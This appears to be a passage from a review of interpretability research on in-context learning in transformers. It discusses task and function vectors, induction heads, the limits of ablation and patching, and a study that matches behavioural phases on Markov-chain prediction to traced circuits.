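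The experiments covered 18 tasks, such as translating words and naming capitals, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With a task vector injected, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their normal accuracy, while models given the query without examples or a task vector reached only 10 to 20%. When the examples demonstrated one task and the injected vector came from another, the model mostly performed the vector's task.

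| Task in the examples | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, without injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

These results are strong evidence of where the information travels, but the models probably knew all these tasks from training. A task vector might therefore only identify a familiar task, which would be recognition rather than learning. Hendel and colleagues converted task vectors into scores for words and found that some gave high scores to words describing the task, such as "translate", that never occurred in the prompt. They don't explain how the model forms the vector or applies it.

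*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, injecting it should work much like giving the model one blended example. This would limit which tasks a single vector can convey, because one example is enough to identify a familiar task but not a linear function of several inputs.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the same kind of information to individual heads. Their function vectors, like those in the comparison with Mamba2, add up the average outputs of the most influential heads. To find these heads, they shuffled the labels in prompts for a task and tested whether setting a head's output to its average ā from the normal prompts would help the model give the right answer y:

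score of head a = p(y | shuffled prompt, with a's output set to ā) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

Todd and colleagues kept the few attention heads with the highest scores over many tasks. Selecting heads improves the result. When they instead added the average of the whole layer-12 activation in GPT-J, the model produced antonyms with only 24.3% accuracy on prompts without examples.

Researchers have since applied similar methods to numerical tasks. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave language models examples of adding an unknown whole number k and traced this ability to a few attention heads. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) studied small linear-attention models trained on regression. In their theory, each layer measures some directions of the unknown weights, and the results so far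 determine what the next layer should measure. Choosing measurements this way helps when the possible weights branch like a tree, but not when they follow a normal distribution. Patching confirmed that the summaries in the middle layers control which information later layers gather, so a function vector can guide a calculation as well as identify a task.

### Which heads matter more?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score induction, they gave the models sequences of 50 random tokens repeated once and measured how strongly each head attended from a repeated token to the token that followed its first copy. They scored heads for function vectors using Todd and colleagues' method, then selected the top 2% of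 heads on each score.

In seven models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the other five the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. But in most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Ablating many induction heads is therefore likely to also remove some heads that carry function vectors.

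Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20% of attention heads, replacing each one's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with 10 examples per prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. The researchers then repeated the test but always kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they mattered about equally.

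On Olsson and colleagues' measure, by contrast, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers in prompts with examples, and then measured how removing them affected answers in such prompts. They selected the induction heads only for how those heads attend to random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Crosbie and Shutova's result on abstract patterns may also stand, because induction heads find and repeat patterns.

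Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy with examples also began to rise, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. One could test this by suppressing induction heads during training, but not by removing them from a finished model.

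### Forcing a model to infer the task

Transformers might fail on unfamiliar prompts because they compare the query directly with the examples without inferring the function. Mittal and colleagues tested this by building explicit models, which can't make that comparison. In these models, one transformer compresses the examples into a short vector, and a second network predicts the output from only this vector and the query. The researchers compared the explicit models with ordinary transformers of the same size on regression, classification and several reasoning tasks.

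The explicit models inferred the right quantities. In most tasks, a linear probe could read the true parameters, such as the weights of a linear function, far better from the short vector than from the raw examples. Yet these models predicted no better than ordinary transformers. When the queries were three times as spread out as in training, both kinds failed badly at regression, though the ordinary transformers did slightly better.

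To find the cause, the researchers first rewarded the explicit models during training for encoding the true parameters, which hardly helped. They then replaced the second network with the correct formula, which for linear regression is the dot product of the weights and the query. The models then solved most of the tasks, even on unfamiliar queries. The main exception was regression on functions computed by neural networks, probably because the networks' parameters are too hard to infer from the examples.

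Mittal and colleagues conclude that the models infer the right quantities but don't learn to use them properly. The second network does use them, since the short vector is its only information about the examples, and altering that vector changed its predictions in the right way. But it lacked a rule for combining weights and query that works at every scale. A researcher can therefore establish that a network contains and uses the right weights, and still not know what it will predict on an unfamiliar query.

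The researchers couldn't find activations in the ordinary transformers that they could alter with the same success. This is weak evidence that these transformers don't infer the weights, because information about the weights could be spread over many layers and positions.

### Testing what a model learns easily

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoid the question of what activations contain. They ask what a model assumes when it has to generalise from very little data. Their inductive-bias probe starts from a proposed set of hidden states, such as the possible positions on a game board. The researchers create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and compare its predictions for new inputs. With outputs of 0 or 1, they use two measures:

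respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model needs to do well on both, since one that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. It was then fine-tuned on functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities in Newton's laws. It often made different predictions for orbits with nearly the same values of these quantities and similar predictions for orbits with very different values. The transformer was also fine-tuned to predict the strength of gravity, and a search for a formula that fitted its answers produced a different, physically meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same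 search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

In the board game Othello, about 90% of the models' top moves were legal. But a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for respecting board positions and 0.624 for distinguishing them, compared with 0.708 and 0.843 for an untrained one. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Other researchers had decoded the board from the activations of Othello models, so a model can contain information without generalising from it.

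Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the test shows what a model learns easily rather than which steps it took before fine-tuning. The result also depends on the training recipe, and a model might compute the state in a form that brief fine-tuning can't use. Vafa and colleagues' definition allows the small datasets to be put in the prompt instead. The test would then be a behavioural test of in-context learning and wouldn't need access to the weights.

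### When an intervention creates its own effect

An ablation can push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a head outputs 5 on every prompt and a later layer subtracts 5. The head carries no information about the prompt, but setting its output to zero gives later layers −5, a value they never received in training, and accuracy may collapse. Replacing the output with its average, 5, changes nothing. But an average can also be abnormal. If a head outputs 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, its average is 0, a value it never outputs.

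The conclusion can depend on the choice of replacement. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other prompts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Yin and Steinhardt's comparison is more reliable in this respect because they got similar results using averages, zeros and the outputs of other heads as replacements.

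Patching only some directions of an activation can change a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first depends on the task, but later layers read only the second, which is always 0 in ordinary use. The activation is (1, 0) on a normal prompt and (−1, 0) on a corrupted one. If a researcher patches only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the corrupted activation becomes (0, 1). Later layers respond to the new second number, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model stores the task along the diagonal. Patching the whole activation would reveal the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and has no effect on the answer.

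This matters for a result from *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They patched 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B's residual stream on prompts about factual relations and restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Patching all the other dimensions restored none of it. Random directions, and directions taken from other tasks, had little effect. These are good controls, and Tang and colleagues warn about such illusions. But the fact that patching the other dimensions restored nothing doesn't rule out an illusion. In the example, patching the direction at right angles to the diagonal gives (0, −1), which wouldn't restore the answer either.

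Other components can also take over after an ablation. A forum post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, describes patching activations from a prompt with examples into one without. The patch first worked at layer 12. Removing all the heads in layers 10 and 11 hardly changed the model's answer, but the patch then first worked at layer 14, and heads in layer 13 became much more active. Removing layer 13 as well delayed this to layer 16. So an ablation with no effect doesn't show that the component was unused. The effects of ablating different components also don't simply add up. Olsson and colleagues note that an MLP might use two heads but work with either one alone.

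### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. A model may have several circuits for the same behaviour, though researchers often speak of finding "the" circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and each circuit could be interpreted in more than one way. Several different algorithms also passed the standard intervention test perfectly. In that test, a researcher matches an algorithm's variables to parts of the network, changes those parts, and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

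Larger models show some of the same problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different components but the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Different sets of heads can also produce function vectors that score equally well. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their outputs differ from the predictions of an averaged model of attention. For one task, Todd and colleagues' method selected only 2 of the same 10 heads, yet the best function vectors from the two sets both scored 0.40.

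Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If a network contains two working copies of a mechanism, a researcher who describes one of them is wrong only if they claim there is no other. That mistake affects claims about components, but the claim about the algorithm can still be correct. Méloux and colleagues' result about algorithms is more serious, because different algorithms can fit the same activations and pass the same interventions. The result comes from toy networks, and tests with more varied inputs might exclude some of the candidates. But until researchers have tried the obvious alternatives, passing an intervention test shows only that an algorithm is compatible with a network's internals, not that the network runs it.

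The table compares the methods by what each one can support.

| Method | What it needs | What it supports | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Activations, and known values of the quantity for training the probe | The activations contain the quantity | The probe computes it, or the model doesn't use it |
| Ablation | Control over a component's output, and random components for comparison | The model needs the component on these prompts | Abnormal activations exaggerate its role, or backups hide it |
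| Patching | Two related prompts, and control over activations | The activation is enough to change the answer | The patch opens a route that the model doesn't normally use |
| Pasting | A place to cut the network, and a new front layer | The upper layers can do the task without the lower ones | The new layer does part of the work |
| Forced inference of the task | Training a modified model from scratch | Whether inferring the right quantities is enough for good predictions | Ordinary transformers may work differently |
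| Inductive-bias probe | A proposed set of states, many small datasets, and usually fine-tuning | Which distinctions the model generalises from | The training recipe determines part of the result |
| Circuit search | Control over many components, and a criterion for success | One set of components can produce the behaviour | Other sets or algorithms meet the criterion equally well |

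## What is found when both kinds of test are run on one model?

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, compared a small transformer's predictions on sequences from Markov chains with those of four known predictors, which have simple formulas for such sequences. They also traced the circuits that produce the transformer's predictions, so a behavioural classification can be checked against the mechanism.

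### Predicting the next state of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A chain with the states A, B and C has nine transition probabilities, such as the probability of moving from A to B. The context is the sequence so far, and the current state serves as the query.

Suppose a model has read

A B A B C A B A B A

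and must predict the next state. It could count how often each state has occurred, which is five times for A, four for B and once for C. Or it could count only what has followed A, which was B all four times. Adding 1 to every count, so that no state gets a probability of zero, gives the formulas

single states: p(j) = (nⱼ + 1)/(n + s)

pairs: p(j) = (mⱼ + 1)/(m + s)

Here nⱼ is how often state j occurs among the n states so far, mⱼ is how often j has followed the current state, m is the number of transitions from the current state, and s is the number of possible states. Counting single states gives A as the most probable next state, with probability 6/13, while counting pairs gives B, with probability 5/7.

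Both of these are generalising predictors. A memorising predictor instead averages the transition probabilities of the training chains, weighting each chain by how probable it is given the sequence. It can calculate the weights from single states or pairs of states.

For example, suppose one training chain usually moves from A to B to C and back to A, and another usually moves in the opposite direction. Each usual move has a probability of 0.8, and every other move, including staying put, has a probability of 0.1. Both chains spend a third of their time in each state, so single-state counts can't distinguish them. The pairs in the sequence favour the first chain by 512 to 1.

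| Predictor | A next | B next | C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single states | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Generalising, pairs | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Memorising, single states | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Memorising, pairs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

### Earlier work on the same task

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences from Markov chains with two or three states, using a new chain for every sequence. The networks first gave every state the same probability, then predicted from single-state counts, and finally switched quite suddenly to pair counts.

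The attention patterns showed that the trained networks count pairs with a form of induction head. In the example, the last A would attend equally to the four Bs that followed an A, and averaging the information at those positions gives the observed frequency of each next state. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it averages over all the matches instead of copying one. Plain averaging leaves out the 1 added to each count, but *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes recent work in which a marker at the start of the sequence has a similar effect to adding it.

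Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, introduced the version with a fixed list of training chains and identified the four predictors in the network's behaviour. They used two tests to distinguish the predictors. The first shuffles the states in a sequence. This preserves the count of each state but destroys the information in the pairs, so only a network that uses pairs should predict much worse. The second tests the network on a new chain and checks whether its predictions are closer to the training chains than to an equal number of newly drawn chains, as they should be if the network is memorising.

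Park and colleagues used these tests to divide the combinations of training time and number of chains into four regions, which they call algorithmic phases. A weighted average of the four predictors also matched the network's outputs almost perfectly. As a demanding behavioural test, Park and colleagues fitted the weights only on training chains, and the same weights correctly predicted how the network's error on new chains would rise and fall during training. Their evidence about mechanism was preliminary, though they could reconstruct training chains from MLP neurons when the network was memorising.

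### The design of the combined study

Gibson and colleagues used a two-layer transformer that had an attention block and an MLP in each layer and represented each position with 64 numbers. The chains had 10 states. Before training, the researchers drew K chains at random and fixed them, with K ranging from 8 to 1,024 in the main experiments. Each training sequence came from one of these chains and was up to 256 states long. K measures task diversity, like the number of weight vectors in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues.

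To measure how far the network was from each predictor, they used

D = ½ E_training[KL(predictor ‖ network)] + ½ E_new[KL(predictor ‖ network)]

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

One average is over sequences from the training chains and the other is over sequences from new chains. KL is zero when the predictions agree. If p in the example is the pairwise generalising predictor and the network's predictions match those of the single-state generalising predictor, KL is 0.26.

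The new chains are important for telling memorising from generalising. On a training chain, both pairwise predictors approach the true transition probabilities as the sequence grows, so the difference between them shrinks. On a new chain, only the generalising predictor does so, while the memorising one converges to the transition probabilities of whichever training chain fits best.

### Phases in the outputs and in the attention patterns

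Early in training, the network's predictions were closest to the single-state generalising predictor for almost every K. With few training chains, they then moved to the single-state memorising predictor and gradually to the pairwise memorising predictor. With many chains, they jumped to the pairwise generalising predictor. With an intermediate number of chains, the network generalised for a while and later gradually shifted to memorising.

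The researchers also measured how much the first layer attends to the previous state, how much the second layer attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and how many positions each layer spreads its attention over. The table lists these measurements alongside the circuits they traced.

| Closest predictor | Attention | Traced circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single states | First layer spread over the sequence | Averages the states and predicts from the average, ignoring the current state |
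| Memorising, single states | First layer spread over the sequence | Averages the states, then uses the average and the current state to retrieve stored probabilities |
| Generalising, pairs | First layer on the previous state, second on states that followed the current one | Averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one |
| Memorising, pairs | First layer on the previous state, second spread over the sequence | Encodes each pair, averages the codes, then retrieves stored probabilities |

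Each behavioural phase corresponds to a different circuit, so classifying the phases by the model's outputs gave the right result. The two single-state phases can be told apart from the outputs or the traced circuits, but not from the attention measurements, because both have the same diffuse attention in the first layer.

When the researchers varied the architecture and the data, the four behavioural phases appeared in every variant except a one-layer network, which never reached the pairwise phases. The traced circuits explain this, since both pairwise circuits need one attention layer to link neighbouring states and another to combine information across the sequence.

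### Tracing a circuit one connection at a time

Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can treat each of them as a separate connection into each later block. Gibson and colleagues counted 23 such connections in their network, treating the inputs to attention queries and keys separately. They then traced each circuit as follows:

1. Run the network on 512 sequences and save the vector that passes along each connection.
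2. Replace the vector on one connection with its average over the 512 sequences, and measure how far the predictions move, using KL.
3. Repeat this for every connection, and keep those whose normalised effect exceeds 0.25.
4. Remove all the other connections at once, and check that the remaining circuit still predicts as the full network does.
5. Add or remove one connection at a time to see whether the circuit needs correcting.

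The fourth step guards against overlooking connections that can replace each other. The researchers corrected three of the four circuits in this way.

The pairwise generalising circuit is a statistical induction head, but its wiring differs from the textbook version. The second attention layer usually reads the states and the first attention layer's output directly, but in this network most of that information passes through the first MLP, which an induction head doesn't need. The researchers suggest that the MLP may clean up the representation of each pair. This extra step isn't visible in the outputs and makes little difference to the algorithm.

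The pairwise memorising circuit works differently. The first attention layer fetches the previous state, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbours into a code λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ). The second attention layer averages the codes over the whole sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second MLP then combines φ with the current state to predict the next state. Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector because it carries information about which chain produced the sequence to the later part of the network.

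The code for a pair can't be just the sum of a vector for each state. The average of such sums would depend only on how often each state occurs, so the two chains that cycle in opposite directions would have the same φ. Memorising from pairs therefore requires the MLP.

To test the role of φ by patching, the researchers ran the network on a sequence from one chain but inserted the φ from a sequence generated by another. The network then applied the other chain's transition probabilities to the current state of the sequence it was reading. This is strong evidence that the network uses φ to identify which chain generated the sequence, because the patch replaced the whole output of the attention layer and the new predictions matched a specific other chain.

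They also asked whether φ contains the identity of the chain or the observed pair frequencies. A simple decoding probe can't distinguish the two, because each carries information about the other. They therefore trained two sets of control vectors, one to identify the chain and one to record the frequencies. When K was not too large for the size of the network, the chain's identity was easier to read from φ than from the vectors trained to record frequencies. The frequencies were never easier to read from φ than from the vectors trained to identify the chain. This suggests that φ encodes which chain is likely, as a memorising predictor requires.

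The circuits are most clearly defined far from the borders between phases. The researchers traced the generalising circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the memorising ones in a network trained on 32. Networks trained on 64 or 128 chains predicted poorly when restricted to the memorising circuit, and adding single connections helped only a little. Patching φ still worked in these networks, so the broad description seems to hold there even though the short list of connections does not.

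### Where the outputs were ambiguous

When K was large, the network's early predictions were close to both single-state predictors. With 10 states and random transition probabilities, most chains visit all states about equally often, so the single-state generalising predictor is always close to uniform. The single-state memorising predictor is also nearly uniform when K is large, because single-state counts fit many training chains about equally well and averaging their transition probabilities evens them out.

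Tracing the circuit distinguishes between the two predictors. In the network trained on 1,024 chains, the current state had almost no effect on the early predictions. This is consistent with the generalising predictor but not with a memorising one, which needs the current state to look up the right transition probabilities.

A better behavioural test might also have distinguished the two predictors. Rearranging a sequence so that it ends in a different state leaves the single-state generalising predictor's prediction unchanged but generally changes the memorising predictor's. The ambiguity therefore comes partly from averaging over random sequences, on which the two make similar predictions.

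The choice of measure also caused a problem when the chains were sparse, with most transition probabilities close to zero. The training loss showed that the network was memorising from pairs, but D did not. The researchers think this is because the memorising predictor can be almost certain of one next state on a new chain, and D becomes large if the network gives that state a low probability.

Classifying a network by its closest predictor can also hide that it contains more than one solution. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained a six-layer network on three common chains and many rare ones. They found that it used one set of directions in its activations to recall the common chains and another, nearly at right angles to the first, to work out new chains. Suppressing the first set removed all the benefit of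 context on common chains but only 13% of it on new ones. Suppressing the second removed nearly all the benefit on new chains and 2% on common ones.

### Competition between circuits

As K increases, the lowest error the network ever reaches on new chains drops sharply at about 94 chains. The outputs therefore show a threshold for generalising, but not its cause. The network might lack the capacity to store more chains, or it might learn to generalise before it has had time to memorise.

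Gibson and colleagues argue for the second explanation. Suppose that the network's prediction is a mixture of two developing circuits a and b:

prediction = θ·a + (1 − θ)·b

Training increases θ when a predicts better than b. A larger θ gives a more of the training signal and b less. The circuit that predicts better early in training can therefore become dominant even if the other would eventually have predicted better. With K close to 94, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed an induction head soon or still had none after 50,000 training steps.

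The researchers tested this by changing how fast each circuit developed. When they slowed the learning of attention to the previous state tenfold, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the second MLP a label for the chain each sequence came from, which makes memorising easier to learn, the threshold rose about tenfold. The first change does not alter the network's capacity, so it is good evidence that this threshold depends on speed. Edelman and colleagues had found a similar conflict between simpler solutions. When they trained networks on chains for which single-state counts were useless, the networks learned to use pairs faster, even when tested on the original chains.

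The sudden jump to pairwise generalising has a separate explanation. The first layer attends to the previous state, and the second layer uses that information to find matches. Neither step is of much use without the other, so the loss hardly falls until both have developed, and then it falls steeply. In a simplified network, Gibson and colleagues showed that small regularities in the data help both steps develop, and predicted that the time before the jump grows as N/log N, where N is the sequence length. A less simplified network trained in the same way followed this rule. But the rule failed for rotary position encoding, which their main transformer uses to represent positions, so the theory doesn't yet explain the timing of the jump in that transformer.

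### A limit on how many chains fit

Between 94 chains and a much higher threshold, the network generalises first and memorises later. Gibson and colleagues estimated the upper threshold by measuring how long the network generalises before its training loss falls below that of the pairwise generalising predictor. This time rose so steeply with the number of chains that the fitted curve became infinite at about 7,000. They also estimated the share of chains the network eventually memorises, which declined beyond about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000. Both estimates extrapolate from shorter lists or limited training, so an upper threshold is plausible but not established.

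To find what sets the limit, they built a minimal version of the memorising circuit. It gives neighbouring pairs directly to the first MLP, averages the outputs into φ, and passes φ and the current state to the second MLP. Making the first MLP deeper hardly changed the number of chains at which memorising stopped being better than generalising. Removing a layer from the second MLP reduced that number about tenfold, and enlarging φ raised it steeply. The bottleneck therefore seems to be retrieving the transition probabilities rather than recognising the chain.

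Yan and colleagues conclude instead that the change from recalling to learning depends on data per chain, not on capacity. In their set-up, the rare chains share a fixed 10% of the training data, so adding chains leaves less data for each. When they kept the data per rare chain constant, the change disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network wider only delayed the change. But a capacity limit would also produce a delay in wider networks. Their result fits well with a race between circuits, since less data per chain slows memorising, but it provides less evidence about a limit at thousands of chains.

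The upper threshold also conflicts with the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which every network eventually memorises its list, however long. Gibson and colleagues expect that a network whose list has more than about 7,000 chains will never memorise it. The two accounts may be hard to tell apart in practice, because a network that has not yet memorised its list looks the same as one that never will.

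### The memorising circuit can also generalise

The minimal circuit has no induction head and can't look for matches. But when Gibson and colleagues trained it on enough different chains and gave φ about 100 numbers or more, it did as well on new chains as the pairwise generalising predictor, the optimal predictor for such chains. A φ of that size can hold the whole table of observed transition frequencies, which has 100 entries for a chain with 10 states. The second MLP can then read the row for the current state. With few training chains, the circuit memorised them, even when φ was large enough to hold the table.

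The same thing happened in the full transformer. The researchers forced its second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, which makes an induction head impossible. Once they widened the network to about 100 numbers per position, all four behavioural phases appeared again, including pairwise generalising.

This is direct evidence that two mechanisms can lead to the same behavioural classification. A researcher who compared both networks with the four predictors would put them in the same phase, even though one finds the relevant transitions by attention when it needs them and the other summarises all the transitions in advance and looks up the right ones. The original network has only 64 numbers per position, which makes an induction head more likely in advance, but the attention measurements and circuit tracing were needed to establish that it uses one.

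### How much carries over to language models?

Language models contain parts that resemble each of the two pairwise circuits. Induction heads match earlier tokens, and task vectors and function vectors carry a summary of the task to the query, much as φ does.

Gao and Gao found that language models label sentences with a version of the matching circuit. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the query sentence with the class stored at each label, and copy the labels that match. They work like induction heads, but match classes instead of identical tokens. The models also have parts that Gibson and colleagues' network lacks. One signal switches the lookup on only when some label has appeared more than once, and about two dozen heads counteract a bias towards the most recent label. Gao and Gao also trained a small transformer from scratch on the labelling task. It developed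 the same parts, though the switch appeared only when they penalised lookups. This supports using small models to study the components of large ones, provided that the training task creates the same pressures.

The two kinds of head also seem to have different roles in language models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing function-vector heads reduces few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does. It also finds that the harm from removing induction heads grows with position in the text and eventually exceeds the harm from removing function-vector heads. This may be because recognising a known task takes less context than estimating a new one. Among the small transformer's predictors, with 128 training chains, the pairwise memorising predictor is close to its best after about 100 states,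 while the generalising one needs about 10,000 to become comparable. But nobody has shown that this difference explains the pattern in language models.

Yan and colleagues looked for their two sets of directions in 12 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. On familiar word tasks, such as translation, the activations moved towards a task's vector as examples accumulated. On unnatural variants of these tasks, they stayed nearly at right angles to the familiar vectors. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. The researchers did not intervene on these directions in the language models, so it isn't known whether they depend on them as the small networks do.

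The behavioural half of the method is harder to apply to language models. Gibson and colleagues could calculate all four predictors because they knew every training chain and the distribution the chains came from. Nobody can write down the memorising predictor for a language model. Researchers can still give the model a sequence from a Markov chain, as *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) does, and measure how its error falls as the sequence gets longer. A low error would show that the model has picked up the transition probabilities, but both the induction head and the task-vector circuit can do this.

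Text also has a more complicated structure than a Markov chain. Yan and colleagues trained a network on sequences with a hidden string of balanced brackets, in which a closing bracket can depend on an opening one far back. The activations reflected the whole string of brackets so far, whereas for Markov chains they had settled into a summary of the task plus the current token. The usual ways of extracting a task vector failed.
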